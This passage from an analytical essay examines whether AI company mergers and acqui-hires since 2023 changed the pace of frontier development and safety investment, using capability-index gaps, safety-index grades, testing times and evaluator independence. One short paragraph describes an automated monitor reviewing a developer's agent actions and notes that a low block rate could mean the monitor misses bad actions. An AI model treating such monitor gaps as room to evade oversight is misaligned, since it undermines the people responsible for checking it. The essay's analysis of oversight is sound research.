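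The evidence on killer acquisitions applies less well to AI developers. A drug is a particular molecule, usually under patent, so a company that buys and shelves it can keep it off the market for years. The methods for training a language model are harder to withhold because they are mostly general and spread when people who know them change jobs. Drug companies also had little reason to shut down the projects they bought when they faced close competitors, as the leading AI developers still do. A developer with only one competitor would have much more reason to shut down what it bought.

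Nuclear plant owners had a regulator with inspectors at every plant and the power to shut a reactor down, so neglect could cost them money long before it caused an accident. Frontier developers face no oversight as strict, and skipping a safety test usually lets them earn revenue sooner. A merged developer may well take more care over faults that customers notice, such as outages and leaks of private data, because those cost it money immediately. Hausman's result gives little reason to expect the same care over dangers that have never yet cost a developer anything.

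The harm from failures in these industries was also mostly limited in place and kind. Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis crossed borders, but most reactor faults stay inside the plant, and a government can repay depositors after a bank fails. Other operators and regulators can then learn from the failure. If an AI system caused a catastrophe large enough to end the industry, as in several of the models, nobody could correct the mistake afterward.

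Keeley's argument needs one more change to fit AI. His bank could win money by gambling, but its future business stayed the same size. A developer that takes a risk and wins may also capture much of the market. If a successful gamble in the earlier example also doubled the bank's future profits, gambling would be worth 0.5 × (20 + 2*V*), or 10 + *V*, while playing safe would still be worth 5 + *V*. The bank would then gamble no matter how valuable its business was. Having more to lose makes a developer careful only if it can't win a comparable amount by being careless, so a merger may not make developers much more careful if they can still gain a lot by taking risks.

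## What AI deals did to the pace of development

The deals AI companies have made since 2023 are a more direct test than drug makers or banks, though a much smaller one. The largest are Google's merger of its Brain and DeepMind laboratories, Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Google's with Character.AI, Meta's with Scale AI, Nvidia's with Groq, and SpaceX's purchases of xAI and then of the coding start-up Cursor. None of them joined two leading developers, so they leave open what a merger at the very top would do, but they can show what happened to the smaller company's work and whether the buyer caught up with its rivals.

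| Deal | Announced | Price | Buyer's next major model or product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain and DeepMind | April 2023 | None, as Google owned both | Gemini 1.0, after 7½ months |
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | MAI-1-preview, after 17 months |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Reportedly about $2.7 billion | Gemini 2.0, after 4 months |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | Muse Spark, after 10 months |
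| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | Chip with Groq's technology, after 12 weeks |
| SpaceX and xAI | February 2026 | $250 billion | Grok 4.3, after 2½ months |
| SpaceX and Cursor | April 2026 (as an option) | $60 billion | Grok 4.5, after 2½ months |

Models take months to develop and chips take years, so a product released within a few weeks of a deal was nearly finished beforehand. A short wait in the last column therefore doesn't mean that the deal had a quick effect. The table leaves out Grok 4.20 for this reason, because xAI released it two weeks after joining SpaceX.

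### Measuring the distance to the leader

A better measure is the gap between the buyer's best model and the leading one before and after the deal. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capabilities index for models released since January 2023. GPT-4, OpenAI's model from March 2023, scores 125.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 161.3. The top score has therefore risen by about one point a month, so a gap of five points is very roughly five months of progress.

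The confidence interval around a recent model's score is often more than ten points wide, so gaps of a point or two are nearly meaningless.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a similar index that covers newer models. But in June 2026 it replaced several of the index's tests and changed the weights of the rest, so scores from before and after that month are on different scales (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

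### Google combines its two laboratories

Google combined Brain, which was part of Google Research, with DeepMind on 20 April 2023. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I*, described this as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In the announcement, *Google DeepMind*, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis promised to make progress faster and to develop AI "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis, who became head of the new unit, told staff in a message published by Google DeepMind (2023) that they needed "greater speed" and simpler decisions. The unit would bring the researchers together with Google's computing power.

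The rest of Google Research initially stayed outside Google DeepMind. A year later, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that more teams would be consolidated, and said similar earlier changes had "helped accelerate our Gemini models". He was judging his own company's reorganisation, so the models' scores are more useful evidence of whether development sped up.

| Google model | Date | Points ahead of (+) or behind (−) the best rival model |
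|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 2023 | −9.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (update) | September 2024 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | −7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | −6.4 |

The first and last rows make Google look weaker than it was, because Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash were not the largest models of their generations. Even without those rows, Google's position didn't improve steadily. It was close behind a year after the merger, then fell seven points behind, and first took the lead in March 2025, 23 months after the merger. OpenAI was ahead again three weeks later. These swings between releases are about as large as any merger effect one might hope to find.

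The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ranks the same models slightly differently from Epoch AI. At the start of 2026, it had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost level, on 50, 49 and 48 points, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Epoch AI places Gemini 3.1 Pro just behind its rivals, but in February the model led the Artificial Analysis index by four points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

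Google then delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, and in mid-2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch put Google roughly 15 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index and outside the top 15 models. Google recovered with Gemini 4. One version, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place in October, when only selected users had access. Its successor, Gemini 4 Neon, followed on 18 November and ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis called Neon a small gain at about 17% lower cost per task.

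The merger helped produce a developer that can reach the front of the field, or at least didn't prevent one. That developer also kept its leaders for a long time by industry standards. Jeff Dean, who had worked with Hassabis and Pichai on combining the teams, stayed for about three years before leaving to start his own company.

### Two start-ups that lost their founders

Microsoft's deal with Inflection came closest to ending a competing project. Inflection had raised about $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation less than a year earlier, according to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, so it was not obviously failing. Microsoft's licence fee was about a sixth of that valuation, and most of the staff moved to Microsoft with co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Inflection still exists, but Shannon (2026), in *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech*, notes that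 it switched from consumer products to licensing its models to businesses.

Microsoft was slow to replace Inflection with a new competitor. Suleyman's group released its first large language model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models, so it probably had little reason to hurry. Epoch AI scores some other Microsoft models, such as Phi-4 (131.0, December 2024), but Phi-4 was a small model from the company's older research division, so its score doesn't measure what the people from Inflection achieved.

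From the outside, the deal looked much like an exit for almost a year and a half. A well-funded team stopped competing under its own name and didn't visibly speed up anyone else. After that, Microsoft had a second source of large models, in addition to OpenAI. Looking only at the first year, an observer would have concluded that the deal slowed the race.

Google's deal with Character.AI in August 2024 had a similar form but probably the opposite effect on the buyer. Google licensed the start-up's technology and rehired its co-founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Character.AI kept most of its staff and its popular service for talking to invented characters, but it decided to rely more on other developers' models, so part of its own model development ended.

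Shazeer had helped to invent the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and he became one of the technical leaders of Gemini. Google first took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro, less than eight months after the deal that brought him back and 23 months after the merger of Brain and DeepMind. Google was also adding chips throughout, so it isn't possible to tell from the scores how much each deal or the added chips contributed.

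### Buying from further down the supply chain

#### Meta and Scale AI

Scale AI was a supplier to AI developers rather than a rival, preparing and labeling the data they use for training. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory.

Scale lost much of its business as a result. Within weeks, it cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors, according to a letter from Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) asking the US competition authorities to look harder at such deals. Google, its largest customer, and many others left because they now regarded it as part of Meta. Losing Scale as a supplier must have inconvenienced Meta's rivals, but other companies also label data, and five months later Google took its longest lead to date on Epoch AI's index.

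Meta's own models improved considerably. Llama 4 Maverick, released two months before the deal, scored 133.0 and was 11.9 points behind the leader. Muse Spark, released ten months after the deal, scored 154.6 and was 3.3 points behind. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap doubled to 6.7 points, which was still about five points smaller than a year earlier.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Scale. The deal gave Meta a new head for its laboratory and closer access to a data supplier, but that summer Meta also hired researchers directly from OpenAI, Google and other developers. It also lost people, including Yann LeCun, its longtime chief AI scientist. By July 2026 Meta was competing on price as well. Artificial Analysis put the cost of a task at $0.26 for Muse Spark 1.1 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, though a low price doesn't make a model more capable.

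#### Nvidia and Groq

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a model after training. On 24 December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a licence to Groq's designs and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and others. Shannon cites reports that about 80% of Groq's engineers moved to Nvidia.

Groq kept its name, its cloud service and the right to license its designs to others, since Nvidia's licence is not exclusive. Simon Edwards became chief executive, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025). But with so few engineers left, Groq will struggle to design the next generation, and licences to its existing designs will lose value quickly as the designs age.

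In a letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) point out that Nvidia announced a processor with Groq's technology on 16 March 2026, 12 weeks after the deal. Designing a chip takes longer than that, so Groq must have done most of the work before the deal. The project therefore continued under an owner that can make and sell far more chips than Groq could.

Nvidia's deal with Groq ended an independent source of supply. OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips for some of its inference because it wanted chips more efficient than Nvidia's. The talks stopped after the deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia.

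Nvidia's deal with Groq could speed up or slow down AI development. If Nvidia builds Groq's designs in larger numbers, every developer that buys them can run its models more cheaply and may have more money left for training. But Nvidia already controls roughly 90% of the market for high-end data-centre graphics chips, and it has less reason to cut prices now that a promising alternative has gone. Neither effect would show up in a capability index, because each would affect nearly all developers at once.

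#### Windsurf, divided between two buyers

Windsurf, which made a coding assistant, shows why counting companies can mislead. In July 2025, after a planned purchase by OpenAI fell through, Google paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and its research team. Cognition, a competing start-up, bought the rest of the company the same month.

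Google released its own coding tool, Antigravity, that November, with Mohan among its leaders, and Cognition continued to sell Windsurf. The deals removed one independent company, but its work continued at two companies, each with more funding than Windsurf had alone.

### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

xAI was close to the frontier before SpaceX bought it. Grok 4, from July 2025, was only 0.9 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. The purchase in February 2026 valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Everything xAI had went to SpaceX, which had no AI laboratory of its own to combine it with.

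xAI fell further behind over the next few months. Grok 4.20 was 1.6 points behind the leader in February, and a test version of Grok 4.3 was 9.0 points behind in April. The two indexes differ on how bad Grok 4.3 was. Artificial Analysis rated it 1,500 at office work, well above its predecessor's 1,179. But xAI had also lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff, according to The Decoder, so it needed people more than chips.

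Cursor made one of the most popular AI coding tools but had far less compute than the developers it was beginning to compete with. In April, SpaceX secured the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their work together, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). SpaceX signed the purchase agreement on 16 June and, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026), completed the acquisition on 14 August.

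xAI trained its next model, Grok 4.5, alongside Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported at its release on 8 July. On the revised Artificial Analysis index the change was large:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 38 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 56 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5 (leader in August) | | 63 |

No other buyer rose so far so quickly. But Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, two days before SpaceX completed the purchase, so the whole rise took place while Cursor was still a separate company. Apparently, a contract to work together was enough to make it happen. However, the two teams may have shared so much only because they expected to have the same owner soon, and an ordinary partnership might have achieved less.

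Compute probably explains part of the rise too. Grok 4.5 answered 52% of factual questions correctly, up from 35%, but its hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model invents an answer, also rose, from 25% to 54%. Artificial Analysis says this is common when models get larger. Training a larger model takes more chips, and SpaceX had plenty without Cursor.

The merger with SpaceX may have mattered most because it gave xAI a way to pay for acquisitions. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* notes that the price was entirely in SpaceX shares. At the February valuations, an independent xAI that issued $60 billion of new shares would have given Cursor's owners 19% of the combined company. SpaceX had to give them less than 5%. Merging with a company that doesn't train AI models can therefore still speed up a race by making the next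 acquisition easier to afford.

Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its release, behind only Anthropic's models. By 9 September OpenAI had moved ahead again, with Artificial Analysis ranking GPT-6 Astra joint first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### Fewer endings than catch-ups

Only the deals with Inflection and Character.AI clearly ended or reduced a start-up's attempt to build its own large models, and closing the project doesn't seem to have been either buyer's goal. Groq's chips and the coding assistants from Windsurf and Cursor all continued under new owners. This fits Bottan and Gautier's suggestion that buyers of AI companies care more about the technology than the product.

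Nearly all the buyers that train frontier models were trying to catch up. Google was behind OpenAI in 2023, Meta had just released a disappointing model, and xAI was losing ground. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, such deals increase the danger by narrowing the leader's lead. No leader has yet bought its closest rival, which is the merger that would reduce the danger most in that model.

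Leads have become much shorter. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for 352 days. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and all for less than 100 days. In 2023 a leading developer could have spent three extra months on testing without losing its lead, but by 2025 it would usually have been overtaken before the tests were finished.

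Deals can explain only a small part of the changes in first place. Most of the models that took first place came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they mostly replaced models from the same two companies.

### The developers that did not merge

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic became a leading developer by merging with another large one. Both have bought smaller companies. In exchange for minority stakes, Microsoft provided much of OpenAI's money and compute, and Amazon and Google provided much of Anthropic's. A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Based on the published scores, Google appears to have made two of the 17 models that led the index after GPT-4, and OpenAI and Anthropic the rest.

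The progress of Anthropic and OpenAI gives some idea of what Google might have managed without its merger. Between December 2023 and February 2026, the score of Google's best model rose by 38 points, Anthropic's by 36 and OpenAI's by 30. Anthropic is the better comparison because it started less than three points ahead of Google, whereas OpenAI started nine points ahead and had less catching up to do.

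If Anthropic shows what a well-funded follower could achieve in those years without a merger, then Google's merger added about two points, or two months of progress, which is far less than the uncertainty in the scores. But Google was much richer than Anthropic and made its own AI chips, so perhaps it should have gained more than Anthropic, though two separate laboratories might have wasted that advantage. Still, the comparison shows that a developer didn't need a merger to close a gap of this size.

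The most important change of method in the period came from OpenAI, which hadn't merged. Its o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, took the lead in September 2024 and raised the top score by more than six points. Within about six months, Google and Anthropic had reasoning models as well. When a laboratory improves by copying a good idea this quickly, the improvement will look like a result of its latest deal.

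### Why before-and-after comparisons fall short

A buyer's score can rise for several reasons at the same time. In simplified form:

change in score = general progress + extra compute + recovery from a bad model + effect of the deal

Only the total on the left can be observed. The gaps above subtract the leader's progress, which removes some of the general progress but none of the other terms.

The largest problem in isolating the effect of deals is compute, because nearly every developer was buying more of it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train Grok-2 in 2024 and 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4 in 2025, a 17-fold increase in less than a year. Epoch AI calls the second figure speculative. Between December 2024 and July 2025, xAI's gap to the leader shrank from 5.8 points to 0.9. In those months xAI bought Hotshot, a small start-up that made video-generation models,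 but no developer of large language models. If SpaceX had acquired xAI at the start of 2025 instead of 2026, the shrinking gap would have made the acquisition look very successful.

Even with reliable figures, adjusting for compute wouldn't solve this, because developers also learn to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, used less than half as much training compute as GPT-4 and scores 24 points higher. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than a fifth as much as its earlier GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's rough estimates, and scores 12 points higher. A merger might help researchers find such savings sooner by letting them share results, but developers that hadn't merged also found them.

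Companies also tend to make large deals after a bad result, when some recovery is likely anyway. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, was only one point behind the leader in July 2024, long before the company's $14.3 billion deal with Scale. Llama 4 was almost 12 points behind. Muse Spark reduced the gap to about three points, which still left Meta a little further behind than it had been two years earlier. Part of the deal's apparent effect may just be the difference between an unusually poor model and an ordinary one.

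One way to address these problems is to compare Meta with a developer that started at the same level and made no such deal. The closest match is probably the Chinese company Alibaba. Its best model scored 133.4 in early 2025, practically the same as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and its best model in April 2026 scored 149.4, a gain of 16.0 points. Meta gained 21.5 points over nearly the same period, so the comparison leaves 5.5 points of Meta's gain unexplained.

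The 5.5 points equal about half a year of progress, the most favourable estimate for any of these deals based on a comparison with another company. The evidence is still weak, because the confidence intervals for the two newest models overlap. American export controls also made it harder for Alibaba to buy the best chips, and Meta could have gained more than Alibaba for that reason alone. The 5.5 points would also include the effect of every other researcher Meta hired that summer.

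A deal can also affect the companies used for comparison. Google and other developers had to find new data suppliers after Meta bought into Scale, and OpenAI lost a possible chip supplier when Nvidia made its deal with Groq. If such a deal slows a buyer's rivals, the buyer will appear to have sped up even if it hasn't. The distinction matters for safety because a deal that closes the gap by holding back the leader slows the frontier, while one that closes it by helping the follower go faster probably speeds the frontier up.

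Estimating what would have happened without the deals is even harder for the start-ups. NAAG's article points out that nobody can observe whether an independent start-up would have failed, changed its business, worked with a larger company or become a serious competitor. If Inflection had a 30% chance of still training frontier models in 2026, Microsoft's deal removed, on average, about a third of a competitor. If the chance was nearer 5%, because Inflection couldn't have kept paying for larger training runs, the deal removed almost no competition, and its main effect on the race was to give Microsoft a team that could build models of its own.

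## Whether consolidation changes safety investment

A public index tracks AI capability, but nobody publishes a comparable series for safety investment. Assessing how a deal affected safety investment therefore means choosing among partial measures: money, staff, compute, testing time, published research and outside scores. Developers report these irregularly and define them differently.

### What developers spend on safety

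The best recent figure for safety investment comes from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which estimates that Anthropic put about 6% of its research compute into safety. The estimate covers a single week in July and relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that developers report how they divide their compute, how much of their AI research AI itself performs, and how well they oversee their AI agents.

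Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers, so it can't be compared directly with the 5% of all compute that every lab put into safety in Gan's race model. In the model's baseline, labs also put 50% of all their compute into capability, so safety got 9% of research compute. Anthropic's share is therefore lower than the model's.

Converting the share into dollars takes some guesswork. According to Gan's reading of the registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026 ahead of its share offering, the company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, up from $1.39 billion a year earlier. If research used between half and three quarters of that, 6% of research spending would be roughly $170–250 million a quarter, compared with about $40–60 million a year earlier. Safety spending can therefore quadruple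 while its priority stays the same. A merger similarly raises safety spending just by combining two budgets.

Measuring safety investment by compute also misses a lot of safety work. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company also doesn't normally break down its compute by use, but runs it as one pool, which it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

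A pledge of a fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of a developer's total as that total grows. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. If OpenAI's compute has since tripled every year, that 20% would be less than 1% of the total three years later. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team working on this problem, and former staff told *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. For comparison, Gan cites a 2024 appeal by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

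The timing of safety work may matter as much as the amount, and annual totals don't show it. Gan compares two plans that take the same value of service away from customers. If a lab spends a constant 14.8% of its compute on safety, the probability of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 57.7%. If it starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and tapers to 5% by the halfway point, the probability falls to 51%. Starting early helps because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger, and because diverting a given share of compute takes less service from customers while there are fewer chips. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the reasoning would also apply to a merger. A merged company that spent its first year reorganising its safety teams could lose more than its yearly budget would suggest.

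#### Staff, testing time and publications

Counting staff used to be a reasonable alternative. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. But job titles change in every reorganisation, and AI systems now do much of the work. Claude, Anthropic's model, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Safety and capability teams may both now run far more experiments without adding staff.

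Some oversight involves very few people. IT之家 reported that in August 2026 an automated monitor examined more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags around 100,000 conversations a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. These figures describe the monitors' workload, and a low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad actions.

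Testing time is closest to what the racing models describe, because a developer in a hurry is expected to cut testing first. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days, down from months. This fits the theory, since OpenAI had not merged with anyone and competition had become much stronger.

But the gap between finishing a model and releasing it no longer depends only on the developer. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July 2026 after a preview limited to "trusted partners". *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had asked for the limit so that it could assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities. A longer delay after a merger might therefore reflect the new model's capabilities or a government request, even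 if the company is no more cautious than before.

Counting published papers is also an imperfect way to measure safety investment, because companies publish less when they feel threatened. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules in the years after its merger and begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. The company could publish fewer papers while doing more research.

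#### Scores from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic led in five of six areas, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). The experts also criticised Anthropic's military work. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry, including its top scorer, was failing on "existential" threats. In the same week, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

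An index like this covers more than spending, and it applies the same criteria to companies that have merged and companies that haven't. Its main weakness is that experts can grade only what they can see. A company that publishes a good policy gains points whether or not it assigns many people or chips to carrying it out.

### Safety teams after a deal

The index allows a rough check on one deal, Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, which came between the first and second editions. An A is worth 4 points on the Institute's scale.

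| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 |

Meta gained 0.45 points over the year, and the other four gained 0.62 on average. So there is no sign that the deal raised Meta's score, and the difference is too small to show that the deal lowered it. The Institute changed its questions between editions, which probably explains some of the general rise.

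Summer Yue, who had led research at Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, became head of alignment at Meta's new laboratory, which gave Meta testing experience it had been short of. But about two weeks before Meta's deal with Scale, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other product risks, and in October 2025 the company cut staff in its risk organisation. Those reviews mostly concern social media products, so neither step is much evidence of how Meta tests its AI models.

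Scale had become an important tester of AI models. It had built Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions, with the Center for AI Safety, and in February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose it as its first outside evaluator. After the deal, Scale continued to publish tests and rankings that compare Meta's models with those of its rivals. Anyone with paid access to a released model can run such tests. But to have a model tested before release, the developer has to hand it over, and a rival of Meta would now be handing it to a company that Meta half owns. Google and others had already moved their data work away from Scale for much the same reason.

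Google's own merger is the most encouraging case. DeepMind brought an established safety team into the combined laboratory in April 2023, and in February 2024 Google DeepMind set up a larger safety and alignment organisation around it. In August 2024, Rohin Shah and other leaders of the original team wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Combined, those increases amount to about 90% in under two years. The laboratory also published its first framework for handling dangerous capabilities in May 2024.

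The safety team's growth doesn't prove that the merger helped, because Google was hiring quickly for AI in general and the team's share of all researchers may not have changed. Release pressure also continued. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. Still, the people Kokotajlo counted at OpenAI, which had not merged, were leaving during the same period, so it is hard to argue that mergers are the usual reason safety teams break up.

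xAI's safety work was thin well before SpaceX bought the company. It released a draft risk framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline for the final version, and launched Grok 4 that July without a safety report, which followed in August. In January 2026, CNN reported that several members of an already small safety team had left. SpaceX announced the purchase in February. Within days, former employees were telling The Verge that safety at xAI was dead as an organisation.

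The deal seems to have changed little when the earlier record is included, although a series beginning in February would make SpaceX look responsible. SpaceX had no AI safety team that could have filled the gap. The former employees were anonymous and had chosen to leave, so they may have been more critical than those who stayed. They described a chief executive, Elon Musk, who regarded safety measures as a form of censorship. He ran both companies, so the merger could not have changed that.

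These three deals suggest that safety investment depends more on the views of whoever is in charge than on whether a deal takes place. A merger between two companies with different attitudes to safety would be a better test, but no such merger has happened between frontier developers.

### When developers buy the testers

Developers have also been buying companies that make testing tools, or hiring their staff. In April 2025, OpenAI hired the team behind Context.ai, which helped companies evaluate products built on language models. That August, Anthropic hired the founders and about a dozen staff of Humanloop, which made similar tools. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software automatically attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses, and said it would maintain Promptfoo's free, open-source version.

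The buyers gain engineers who know how AI products fail in practice, and they can build the start-ups' tests into their own products. The loss of independence has been limited so far, because these start-ups mostly helped customers check their own applications and did not decide whether a frontier model was too dangerous to release. A company that distrusts OpenAI's version of Promptfoo can also use another tool.

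It would be more serious if a developer bought an organisation that judges developers. METR, a nonprofit, is the leading example of such an organisation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access to models and free use of them. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In September, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, so the finding was awkward. An evaluator owned by Anthropic might have reached the same estimate, but it would have had less reason to publish it two weeks before the company's shares went on sale.

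Outsiders also catch mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey was weak evidence for other reasons, including its small sample. The counting error was minor, and someone inside Anthropic could easily have spotted it, but a company's own staff have less reason to look for errors whose discovery would make the company seem less safe.

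Even METR's independence has limits. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the report had been redacted. But because Anthropic has rivals, readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

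#### What pooled testing could add

The mathematical model in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) provides a technical case for bringing testers together. It places dangers on a single scale of severity and treats the most severe danger that any test has revealed as the result of testing. This result can only underestimate what an AI system is capable of, by an amount that depends on the sensitivity of the tests, *r*. If *r* is the same at every level of severity, the chance that testers notice that a system has passed a danger threshold is 1 − e^(−*rd*), where *d* is how far past the threshold the system already is.

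Suppose *r* is 1 and the model is one unit past the threshold. The testers then have a 63% chance of noticing. If a second team runs its own tests on the same model, and the two teams' blind spots are unrelated, their sensitivities add. This raises *r* to 2 and the chance of noticing to 86%, and the average underestimate falls from about one unit to half a unit.

A merged company could get this benefit if it kept both teams and both sets of tests. If it let the second team go as a duplicate, sensitivity would drop back to 1 and the company would be no better at finding dangers than either original company. Two teams trained in the same tradition would probably share some blind spots, so 86% is an upper estimate. Rivals could also share their tests without merging, and each would then learn what the other's tests reveal about its model.

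Bova and colleagues see competition as an obstacle to good testing because it can keep developers from building up the resources that sensitive tests require and from acting on worrying results. A merger might ease both problems, but their model is theoretical, and they don't compare markets with different numbers of developers.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety commitments cover how they will treat rivals. The oldest example is OpenAI's 2018 charter. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter was still on OpenAI's website at the end of 2025, after the company had restructured to raise more money.

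If OpenAI kept its promise, it would stop competing and use at least some of its researchers or chips to help the leader. This would be consolidation without a purchase. Like a merger between the leader and the runner-up, it would let the leader be more careful but also help it go faster.

OpenAI seems unlikely to keep its promise to assist a rival. OpenAI itself decides whether the rival shares its values, is careful enough, and is likely enough to succeed, and the charter leaves the details to be worked out case by case. By 2026 OpenAI also had investors who had put money into it as a competitor. Keeping the promise would be most expensive when a rival met the condition, because OpenAI would be giving up a market that was about to become extremely valuable.

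By contrast, newer clauses let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival has none. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind warned more generally in its February 2025 framework that whether Google followed its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

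Such clauses are sensible in that one more developer's restraint protects almost nobody if a dangerous capability is already freely available. But the reasoning becomes circular when every developer has a similar clause, because a single careless release can loosen the rules for all of them.

The number of developers matters here in a way the racing models leave out. Suppose each rival has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one of them does so is 41% with five rivals, 34% with four, and 19% with two. Consolidation among rivals therefore makes it less likely that anyone can use the exception, provided that a merged company is no more careless than the companies that formed it. The benefit disappears if a careless company takes over a careful one.

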